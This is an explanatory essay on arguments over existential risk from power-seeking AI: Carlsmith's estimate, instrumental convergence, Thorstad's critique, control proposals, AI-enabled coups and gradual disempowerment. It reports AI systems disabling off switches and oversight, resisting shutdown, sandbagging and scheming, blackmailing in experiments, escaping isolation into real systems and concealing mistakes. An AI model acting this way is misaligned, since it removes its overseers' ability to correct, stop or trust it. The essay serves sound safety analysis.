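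Experts disagree sharply about whether people would correct such a system in time. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. One guest, computer scientist Yann LeCun, argued that every breakthrough has brought countermeasures. He expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative AI the way filters block spam, and advances to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Another guest, computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, compared permanent control of superintelligent AI to a perpetual motion machine. He thinks this control would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.

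Neither argument settles the matter. Yampolskiy shows that nobody can guarantee safety forever, but he does not show that failure is likely this century. LeCun cites past breakthroughs that left people able to respond, but the dispute is over whether advanced AI would do the same. The two men agree about the state of current technology, and both consider human extinction unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern across the debate on existential risk, where the two sides seldom disagreed about present facts and mostly disagreed about forecasts and about cause and effect.

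Carlsmith was most confident in the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Some philosophers see no loss if future people never exist, and others think AI successors might live better than we do. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI could turn out to be right, but he objects to people losing power by accident, before they have understood the choice.

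### Intelligence and goals

Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that intelligence and final goals are independent, so almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal. This claim is usually called the *orthogonality thesis*. If it is correct, even a highly intelligent system would not necessarily recognise a bad goal and drop it.

Carlsmith gives the example of a chess program built to lose. Making the program more intelligent would make it better at losing. It would not start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, even once it had learned exactly what people mean by "good". Someone who thinks that moral truths motivate any mind that understands them will disagree, but they would have to explain at what point the program's goal would change.

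The orthogonality thesis is weaker than people on both sides often suppose, because it covers only what is possible in principle, a point Carlsmith credits to the philosopher David Chalmers. In practice, intelligence and decent goals might well go together, for instance because developers train AI on vast amounts of human writing and select for good behaviour. The thesis means that we can't rely on intelligence alone to make AI safe, but it doesn't show that bad goals are likely.

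### The same means for different goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom developed this idea, now known as *instrumental convergence*, arguing that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources, better technology and their own survival.

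Suppose again that an AI system plans an airline's flights and has the goal of cutting the fuel bill by a tenth. It would succeed 90% of the time if left running, but there is a 20% chance that the managers will shut it down first. Its chance of success is therefore 72% (0.8 × 0.9) if it leaves the off switch alone and 90% if it disables the switch. With the same probabilities, disabling the switch would also raise its chance of achieving any other goal, such as finding a cure for malaria or losing at chess.

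The result changes if the system has a second goal. Let success be worth 100 points, so that disabling the switch raises the expected score from 72 to 90. If the system loses more than 18 points by defying the managers, the best plan is to leave the switch alone. The danger therefore depends on how much the system values its other goals compared with how much it could gain by defiance. A 20-point penalty is enough to stop it from disabling the switch to gain 18 points, but would not be enough to stop it from taking over the airline if that could add 500.

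### Reading human motives into the argument

Carlsmith says explicitly that an AI need not hate people to harm them. It could have reason to harm them if they threaten its objectives or compete with it for resources. The fuel planner, for example, disables the switch because its plan works better without it. People often retell the argument as a story about ambition or revenge, and sceptics reply that a computer has no reason to resent anybody. The sceptics are right about that, but the argument doesn't depend on resentment. Whether only evolved creatures desire dominance is a separate dispute.

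This mistake usually shows in words like "hate", "enslave" and "fear of death", or in the question "Why would a machine want to rule the world?" An easy check is to replace the emotion with "because that would help it reach its goal" and see whether the sentence still makes sense. Even specialists make this mistake. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) compares a change in an advanced agent's programming to the "death" of its current purpose, but the argument needs only the claim that an agent with a different goal will do less for the old one.

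The opposite version of the mistake is to assume that AI has human scruples. Most people wouldn't seize an airline to save fuel, because they care about many other things. An AI would care about those things only if its training had led it to.

### Carlsmith's calculation

In 2021, Carlsmith estimated the probability that each step of his argument would hold by 2070. He divided the steps a little differently, combining capability with planning and adding a premise about incentives. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so the probabilities can be multiplied together.

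| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building capable, planning AI becomes feasible | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
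| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The answer was about 5%, and Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for similar scenarios that don't meet one of the premises. He called the numbers unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he revised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for each premise.

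The calculation helps identify which disagreements matter. Raising the probability that aligned systems prove much harder to build from 40% to 80% doubles the total to 10.3%. If people are much better at stopping the damage from spreading, so that the probability of disempowerment falls from 40% to 10%, the total is 1.3%. Faster progress in AI raises the total less than one might expect. Even certainty that capable, planning AI will be feasible gives only 7.9%, and certainty about incentives as well gives 9.9%. To get above 10% within these six premises, Carlsmith must also have become more pessimistic about alignment, power-seeking or correction.

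Splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the final estimate, because most people hesitate to call anything 99% likely. Someone who gives six premises 90% each gets 53% for all six together. If they split every premise in two and again give 90% to each, they get 28% for the same argument. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy".

It is also hard to fully imagine that all the earlier premises have come true. If misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, people have ignored many warnings, so perhaps the probability of disempowerment should be 60% rather than 40%, which would raise the total to 7.7%. And since catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, the product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

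Errors can also push the estimate up. A detailed story makes each step seem natural, and an argument with few steps can hide conditions that all have to hold. Carlsmith suspected that such specific pictures of the future are usually wrong, and he noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, giving them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was weak reassurance, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

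Researchers still multiply in this way. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores current AI systems on capabilities, misaligned motives and weakened control, and multiplies the three scores. Multiplying reflects the idea that even a very capable system poses no danger of this kind if its motives are good. The product is meant for comparing systems and is not the probability of losing control.

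### Thorstad's objection

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the step from having goals to seeking power. He separates three claims that people tend to conflate: that power would help an agent reach many different goals, that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power, and that many of them would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. The argument depends on the third claim, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", but he thinks the argument's defenders have supported only the two weaker ones.

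Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Likewise, showing that power is useful to an AI does not show that it would sacrifice everything else to get it. Showing that AI will be misaligned is not enough either, because a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. The argument works only if the AI places far too little value on human control, or has a main goal that could become important enough to outweigh that value.

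In a well-known example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone alive tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused on the grounds that the aim was to save lives. He argues that today's language models understand instructions far too well to make this mistake, and that the famous experiments with coins, keys and tomatoes used very simple systems.

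He also criticises attempts to prove the claim mathematically. The best known is by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that, in a certain sense, most possible goals favour keeping options open. In a simplified version of their example, an agent can shut down, enter a left-hand room with one place to settle, or enter a right-hand room with two. Shutdown comes first in a quarter of the possible rankings of these four outcomes, so an agent with a randomly chosen ranking would avoid shutdown three times out of four.

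Thorstad replaces the off switch with "Dreamland", a network of states in which the agent does something harmless, like counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has ten places to settle, ten of the 13 final outcomes are in Dreamland, so by the same reasoning the agent would now end up there 77% of the time. The example seems to me to show that counting outcomes is a bad way to predict what an agent will do, since otherwise we could make AI safe just by adding a Dreamland. The theorem is therefore little help in predicting what real systems will do, because their goals come from training and not from a random draw.

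The informal argument holds up better. Carlsmith needs only some released systems to seek power, whereas Thorstad's third claim concerns a wide range of intelligent agents. Carlsmith also adds up the effects of many systems, so humanity could lose control without any single system aiming at total power. Thorstad could reasonably answer that a few bad systems would face many good ones, as well as people trying to stop them. That is a reason to think correction might succeed, and so that catastrophe is less likely, but it doesn't challenge the step from having goals to seeking power.

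GPT-4o's refusal is weak evidence too, because a model can describe the right action and then do something else. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical, then took part in it in a simulated business and rationalised doing so. Price-fixing is far less serious than conquest, but the case shows that moral understanding doesn't guarantee moral behaviour, even in systems much more advanced than the agent with the bucket.

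Thorstad argues that nobody has established the claim, not that it is false. A reader who agrees with him could cut Carlsmith's 65% for power-seeking to 10%, which would lower the total from 5.1% to 0.8%. To go much lower, they would need a positive reason to expect that training will give very capable systems strong enough scruples.

### What tests of current systems have found

In laboratory settings, researchers have found unintended goals, deception and resistance to shutdown in current AI systems, at least in simple forms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that disabled simulated oversight when told to achieve a goal "at all costs", and then made false statements about it. Other models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*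 (2026) reports that controlled experiments have also produced attempted self-preservation and blackmail under specific circumstances.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research tested models across dozens of scenarios for covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to a task. They found such behaviour in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*. OpenAI said at the time that it had no evidence that its released models could suddenly start scheming in seriously harmful ways. In July 2026 Apollo tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *Scheming research* reports no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with.

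AI models rarely seek power in ordinary settings. Azarm and colleagues gave seven leading models a total of 2,800 routine computer administration tasks and looked for actions such as taking more access than a task required. In some conditions, they warned the model that poor results would lead to its termination. After correcting for errors in the automated grading, they estimated that models sought power in between 0% and about 5% of cases. Their method detected power-seeking every time they explicitly told models to seek power, so the low rates probably don't result from the method failing to notice it. The models cheated on tasks and resisted changes to their goals more often than they sought power.

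These results fit the sceptics' view better than the laboratory demonstrations do. The results differ partly because of method, since telling a model to succeed at all costs tests what it can do, while giving it routine work shows what it usually does.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) judged 19 studies of earlier AI systems on whether each measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole of the behaviour, and had findings that would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for deception, self-preservation and reward hacking (scoring well by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task) as "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability. No study did well on whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. The two studies of whether AI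 could copy itself and keep running gave conflicting results.

The most serious evidence comes from accidents. In 2026 Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. Anthropic first thought the models had simply mistaken real targets for simulated ones. After a closer look, it concluded that they had tended to disregard evidence that the targets were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulated repeat of one exercise, the worst of the models, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

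Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between systems and no attempt to hide what had happened. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that today's AI seeks power for its own ends. They are better evidence for the other half of the argument, that a system can cause harm its developers never intended when that harm helps it finish a task. Russell's cancer example involves the same kind of harm on a much larger scale.

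### Treating good behaviour now as proof about stronger systems

Companies can truthfully report that their models are improving. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't mean much stronger systems will be safer still.

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quoted Apollo's view that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were little evidence either way, because the model so often recognised that it was being evaluated. OpenAI reports in its system card that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) said that seeing far fewer signs of bad behaviour in future models could make it *more*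 concerned, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

METR's worry is reasonable, but it could easily become an argument that no evidence can refute. If bad behaviour is evidence of danger, then good behaviour must be some evidence of safety, other things being equal. METR had specific reasons for doubt, including incidents in which the model had tried to have evidence of misalignment concealed. METR proposes deeper access to companies' internal systems, which would help outsiders tell a model that behaves well from one that has become better at passing tests.

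Passing tests is also weaker evidence that a system is aligned when the system has little to gain by failing them. A misaligned system that is too weak to take power may serve its own goals best by being useful, and Carlsmith points out that it might keep behaving well long after its release, until circumstances changed. Its good behavior while weak wouldn't show that it would behave well once it could take power.

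The number of tests matters even for systems in use today. Azarm and colleagues gave each model 400 tasks. If a model sought power in none of them, and the tasks were independent, its true rate of power-seeking could still be as high as about one in 130, at the usual 95% confidence level. Zero in 400 is a good record for an assistant, but at that upper rate, a system that handles a million tasks a day would seek power in thousands of them.

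A more capable AI system can also pose more risk even if it behaves better. If it misbehaves half as often but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected harm is five times as great. In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, but also as the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of the model's system card. The company still called that risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

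Testing can also miss problems in current models. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as the company later found in the security incidents. It had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no solution within the permitted bounds.

The mistake is easiest to spot when someone supports a claim about future AI only with a rate measured on current models. They also need a reason to expect the same rate in a system with greater abilities, more access and more to gain. People who cite a blackmail experiment as proof of a coming takeover need such a reason too. Someone reassured by the administrator tests might lower Carlsmith's 65% for power-seeking to 50%, which reduces his total from 5.1% to 4.0%. Replacing the 65% with the 5% from those tests would reduce the total to 0.4%, but that assumes future systems will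 behave like the ones Azarm and colleagues tested.

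## Checking the argument that capable AI is safe if people can control it

Many people who doubt that AI threatens humanity accept that it may become extremely capable. They argue that a capable system is dangerous only if it escapes human control, and that people can prevent this. The argument has three steps:

1. AI could take power from humanity only if it were both very capable and outside human control.
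2. People will keep very capable AI under control.
3. Very capable AI therefore doesn't threaten humanity.

The first step is the claim that if people keep control, AI will not take over. This is almost true by definition, because a system under people's control can't hold power against their will. The second step is a factual claim about the future and is much harder to establish. People often defend it by showing that engineers can build controllable systems, but this doesn't show that developers will build them.

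The conclusion also claims more than the first two steps support. They rule out a takeover by AI, but the people in control of a system could still use it to cause an existential catastrophe. The full risk has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(control lost) × P(catastrophe if lost) + P(control kept) × P(catastrophe if kept)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have a 5% chance of losing control of AI and that half of such losses end in catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe from losing control is then 2.5%. Suppose also that if people keep control, there is a 1% chance that they bring about a catastrophe with AI anyway. This adds 0.95%, for a total of about 3.5%. If better engineering cuts the chance of losing control to 0.5%, the total falls to about 1.2%. That is a large improvement, but about four-fifths of the remaining risk comes from AI that people control. Anyone who says that controllable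 AI is safe assumes that this part of the risk is zero.

### Tools, services and guardrails

One way to keep control is to build AI that answers questions and leaves people to act on the answers. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). His example was Google Maps, which works out and displays a route but does nothing to make the driver follow it. Karnofsky called such a system a *tool* and thought extremely capable AI could work the same way. He later became much more worried about AI and wrote the Cold Takes essay on how AI systems could overpower people.

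As a tool, the AI system that plans an airline's flights would compare schedules, print the best one and stop. Disabling its off switch would not improve any schedule on its list, so the argument from instrumental convergence would not apply.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, developed a larger version of the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a narrow task and limited time and resources. For the airline, one service might forecast demand, another draft schedules and a third look for errors. Together, such services could outperform any human team, even at developing better AI, without any of them having a long-term goal.

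Both proposals rely on people being able to judge what they receive. A manager who can't follow the reasoning behind a schedule has to approve it on trust, which gives her hardly more control than if the system had acted by itself. Engineers could also connect Drexler's services so that each one's output triggers the next, and build an agent without planning to.

Yann LeCun wants AI that acts within fixed limits. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he described a system that predicts the results of possible actions and chooses the plan with the lowest "cost". Part of this cost comes from objectives that designers hard-wire and training cannot change. LeCun has since argued that some of these objectives could serve as guardrails. For example, a kitchen robot with the goal of making dinner might have a guardrail against moving a knife quickly near a person, and it would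 carry out only plans that satisfied both. Today's language models learn from examples to refuse harmful requests, and users sometimes find wording that gets around this training. LeCun's robot would check every plan against the guardrail, however the user phrased the request.

The guardrail can still fail if the robot doesn't notice a child behind it, or if the designers forgot about boiling water. "Don't harm anyone" covers more cases but is far harder to turn into a formula. A more capable planner is also better at finding plans that satisfy the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose, like the agent that put a bucket over its head. LeCun compares writing guardrails to writing laws, and expects engineers to improve them gradually. That is a sensible approach for kitchen robots, but for much more powerful systems it would work only if people could still revise the guardrails after the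 first serious mistakes.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed *Scientist AI*, a system that would understand the world without pursuing goals in it. It would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, or an event to happen, and explain why. Researchers could use it to develop hypotheses or to help design safer AI, and companies could use it to check what their agents propose to do.

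*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how the central component, the Predictor, is supposed to avoid having goals. A model that learns to imitate human writing might pick up people's drives as well as their knowledge. The first measure is therefore to have the Predictor treat most texts in its training data as records of what somebody claimed. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The system would record that the company said this, and use all the evidence to judge separately whether the product is safe.

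As a second measure, developers would score the Predictor during training only on how well it explains a fixed set of data. The effects of using its predictions would never change its score in that training run, so the training would not reward predictions for changing the world. For example, a forecast that an announcement would cause a bank run would not score higher if the forecast itself caused one.

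When the Predictor checks an agent's work, it estimates the probability that a proposed action, such as installing a software patch, will cause specified harms. Surrounding software blocks the action if that probability is too far above the risk of doing nothing. To let a dangerous plan through, the Predictor would usually have to underestimate the harm in many answers, and in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce such a Predictor by accident, and they prove a bound of this form:

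P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ R × C

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they score in training. C is the most that training could accidentally multiply that share. To use made-up numbers, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The safety of a real system would depend on the true values. The paper gives reasons to think that R and C are small, but it doesn't measure them for a working system.

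Even a very clever Predictor should gain nothing by learning to make the world easier to predict, since its training data would already be fixed. A hidden goal that arises by chance inside the Predictor is harder to rule out. Bengio and colleagues expect such a goal either to show up in the Predictor's explanations or to cause a pattern of errors that training penalises, but they acknowledge that the goal might involve beliefs the system can't put into words.

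Even if the proof applies to a real Predictor, it covers only harm from the Predictor's own misalignment, not harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build around it. The 2025 paper describes how easily someone could build such an agent by repeatedly asking the system how to achieve a goal, carrying out its advice and telling it what happened.

### AI as a normal technology

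Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, rely more on society than on any particular design. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital, for example, has to satisfy doctors, regulators and insurers before it can hand its patients over to a new model.

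This delay would give people time to find problems. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control AI without approving its every action or giving it perfect values. Engineers already limit what software can access, monitor it, and install automatic shutoffs. Companies have reason to do the same with AI, since an unreliable agent is bad for business. They are also unlikely to trust a system with important decisions until it has done well with minor ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work.

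History gives this view some support. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) reviews major upheavals from the invention of writing to the internet and finds that societies eventually absorbed all of them. But this record is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a technology had destroyed civilisation, nobody would be around to review it. Makrehchi thinks that people can govern most uses of AI with familiar methods but that the extreme risks might be different. To tell whether the historical pattern still holds, he suggests checking, among other things, whether audits and incident reports reduce harm faster than AI creates it, and whether AI systems start to improve themselves without human oversight.

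The most serious gap in the argument from slow adoption is that an AI system can cause harm before anyone adopts it. A developer trains and tests a model for months before any hospital uses it, and during that time it may be more capable and less thoroughly checked than any model on the market.

### Why companies build agents anyway

Suppose the airline's planner suggests 500 schedule changes a day and a manager needs ten minutes to check each one. The checking takes 83 hours, a full day's work for eleven people. A competitor that lets its planner make the changes directly saves those salaries and responds to a storm immediately. The writer Gwern Branwen predicted this pressure to let AI act directly in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He added that agents would tend to become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which experiments to run and what to learn from next.

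Developers face similar pressure from each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both heading for stock market listings. A company that uses a fifth of its computing power for monitoring has less left for research and customers than a competitor that doesn't. Governments add to the pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that if the United States tries to reach superhuman AI before China, both countries might cut back on safety, although the paper finds little sign that China is racing yet.

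Competition doesn't always make products dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying is very safe, partly because regulators ground unsafe aircraft and passengers avoid airlines that crash. Narayanan and Kapoor point to driverless cars, where companies with poor safety records have dropped out while more careful ones have expanded. Both examples depend on crashes being visible, hurting the company responsible and leaving the industry able to learn. A loss of control over AI might meet none of those conditions, so markets alone cannot support the factual claim.

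### What happened at OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to see their full abilities and was relying on isolation to contain them. The models got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

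In August, OpenAI revealed that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI had judged that its unreleased Astra model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its policy required a pause at that level. Anthropic replied that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, although it too has found its models breaking into real organisations' systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that neither company was stopping.

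*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in mid-September that OpenAI's models had also concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use and put files on the public internet. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to expand responsibly at full speed.

Four days later, an agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Automatic monitoring spotted the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent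 barriers. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again.

In November, OpenAI set out its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now trains its leading models without an internet connection, and teams of its strongest models keep trying to break through the barriers so that staff can find weaknesses. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also use a central system to cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds, even if the researchers didn't include a stop function in their own programs. A model must pass one safety review before staff can use it in their ordinary work and another before its public release.

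These events are evidence for both sides. A leading developer lost some control of its AI more than once, in systems it had specifically tried to isolate. But people noticed, stopped the work, found the faults and built something better within months. Many security experts told reporters that basic precautions would have prevented many of the incidents. That supports the claim that people *can* control today's AI but weakens the claim that they *will*, since one of the world's richest AI companies had not taken those precautions. OpenAI attributed the failures to both gaps in its security and models improving faster than it had expected.

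The 35 seconds are counted from when someone gives the order, while much of the two-and-a-half-hour delay in September came before that, as people worked out what was going on. The automatic stop should help most when the monitoring recognises the problem. It would do little about a system that had already copied itself to computers elsewhere, because OpenAI can halt only what runs on machines it controls.

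OpenAI also ends its strictest isolation before release, when staff start using a model in their daily work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code, and OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on the model's own good behaviour. The company calls this a major change in risk. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI also says that alignment alone is not yet good enough to prevent harm during research.

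Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree partly about whether people can recover from AI failures. So far people have recovered. Suppose, though, that there is one serious failure a year and people have a 99% chance of recovering from each. The chance of at least one unrecovered failure over twenty years is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If more capable systems reduce the chance of recovery to 95%, the chance of an unrecovered failure rises to about 64%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a good record with current systems is not enough. People have to remain able to recover as AI improves, or serious failures have to become much rarer.

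### Obedient AI in a coup

Suppose people do keep control of AI. Anyone who wants to seize a country still faces the old problem that other people may refuse to help. When hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, their coup collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. An insider at an AI company might build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. In each case, the AI would be doing what somebody intended. Obedient AI could also benefit a government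 planning a war or a terrorist planning a mass killing, since the terrorist would no longer need accomplices who might inform on him.

A coup in one country would become an existential catastrophe only if it led to a permanent world dictatorship. Dictatorships have usually ended when soldiers deserted, allies turned on the leader, foreign powers intervened or a successor changed course. A regime with obedient AI might not need soldiers or allies, but it would still have to defeat every foreign power and survive its leader's death.

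One reply is that AI-enabled coups are a problem of human conflict, and that blaming AI for them is like blaming rifles for firing squads. That label is reasonable, but it doesn't show that controlled AI is safe, because AI, unlike rifles, could replace the people who carry out the orders. A better reply is that society can prevent such coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers make their systems refuse to assist a coup, whoever gives the order, that independent experts check the systems for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the most powerful ones.

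These measures could work, but the first limits people's control over AI. An AI system that refuses a president's illegal order is safer for the public because the president can't make it do whatever he likes. Someone then has to decide which orders it may refuse and make sure it doesn't also refuse legitimate correction.

### Losing influence one step at a time

People can lose power without anyone seizing it. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people influence even between elections, because they can strike, resign or refuse to fight.

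If AI does nearly all the work more cheaply, that influence could fade. A company whose managers insist on making the decisions would lose business to one that leaves them to AI. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or fear their anger. AI might also write most of the news and advise most officials, which would make it harder for people to notice what they are losing or agree on what to do about it. Each step could be voluntary, and each system could obey its owner. Grey and Segerie classify such harms as systemic because they arise from the way many systems interact and can occur even if no single system misbehaves.

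Optimists have several good answers. People would still own the machines and have the right to vote. Retired people do little paid work but have a lot of political influence in many democracies. Obedient AI could also help people defend their interests by explaining laws, exposing corruption and warning them about this process. And a gradual change would give them many chances to reverse it.

The main question is whether legal rights would last if the people who held them were no longer needed. States that live off oil are the nearest comparison, though not a close one. Many of them are autocracies whose rulers depend little on taxing their citizens. Norway, however, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from people's work. But most Norwegians still have jobs, and Norway still needs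 them as officials, police and soldiers. No society has yet functioned without depending on its people in this way, so the evidence doesn't justify confidence either that people would keep their influence or that they would lose it.

### One system, different commanders

An AI system that always obeys its commander and can do the work of soldiers, officials and hackers could be safe under one commander and dangerous under another. It threatens nobody if a health ministry uses it to develop a malaria vaccine, but a president could use the same system to stay in office illegally. If he needs 20 military units and government agencies to cooperate, and each independently has an 80% chance of obeying him, the chance that all 20 obey is only about 1%. If the system can take over the work of 15 of them, he needs only the other five to obey, and the chance of that is about 33%.

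| Who has the system | Calculation | Chance that the coup succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.8²⁰ | 1.2% |
| Only the president | 0.8⁵ | 33% |
| The president and three opponents, each with a 50% chance of stopping him | 0.8⁵ × 0.5³ | 4.1% |

The system is equally obedient in the last two rows. In reality, units would watch each other before deciding, so their choices would not be independent, and a coup without AI would probably have more than a 1.2% chance of succeeding. But as long as human refusal was a real obstacle, the system would still make a coup much easier if only the president had it, and giving it to his opponents would remove most of that advantage.

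Spreading such a system widely protects people against a coup because rivals can block each other, but it may not protect them against a deadly virus. Suppose the system could help its commander make one, and that each commander has a one in 1,000 chance of trying in any given year. With one commander, the chance of an attempt is 0.1% a year. With 1,000 independent commanders, the chance of at least one attempt is 63%, and the other 999 systems would protect people only if they could stop an outbreak. The safest number of commanders therefore depends on which catastrophe the assessor is considering, and on whether AI is better at attack or defence.

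### What to ask when someone says a system is controllable

An assessor who is told that an AI system is controllable should first ask who controls it. A claim that "humanity" does usually means that nobody has answered this question. A company's engineers may be able to shut a system down while the public has no say in how they use it. At OpenAI, an internal safety group can review decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. That is better than leaving everything to one executive, but it doesn't settle who could overrule the committee or what would happen if a government demanded access.

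The claim should also specify the level of capability it covers. Barriers that hold one model may not hold the next, as OpenAI found in July. Using OpenAI's strongest models to attack its barriers is a good way to keep the tests up to date, but those models can't show what a much stronger one would find, and a misaligned one might not report everything it found. If a company says its next system will be controllable, the assessor should ask which tests the system must pass and what the company will do if it fails.

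People can also abandon good controls when keeping them would put them at a disadvantage. A company might stop paying for monitoring if a competitor were ahead, and a government might stop keeping people in charge of its weapons if it were losing a war. Days after OpenAI's second pause began, Condon reported President Trump's view that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". A safeguard that the law requires of every developer will probably survive competition better than one that a single company adopts voluntarily. If a company has already paused when doing so set it back, that is better evidence that it will pause again than a promise would be.

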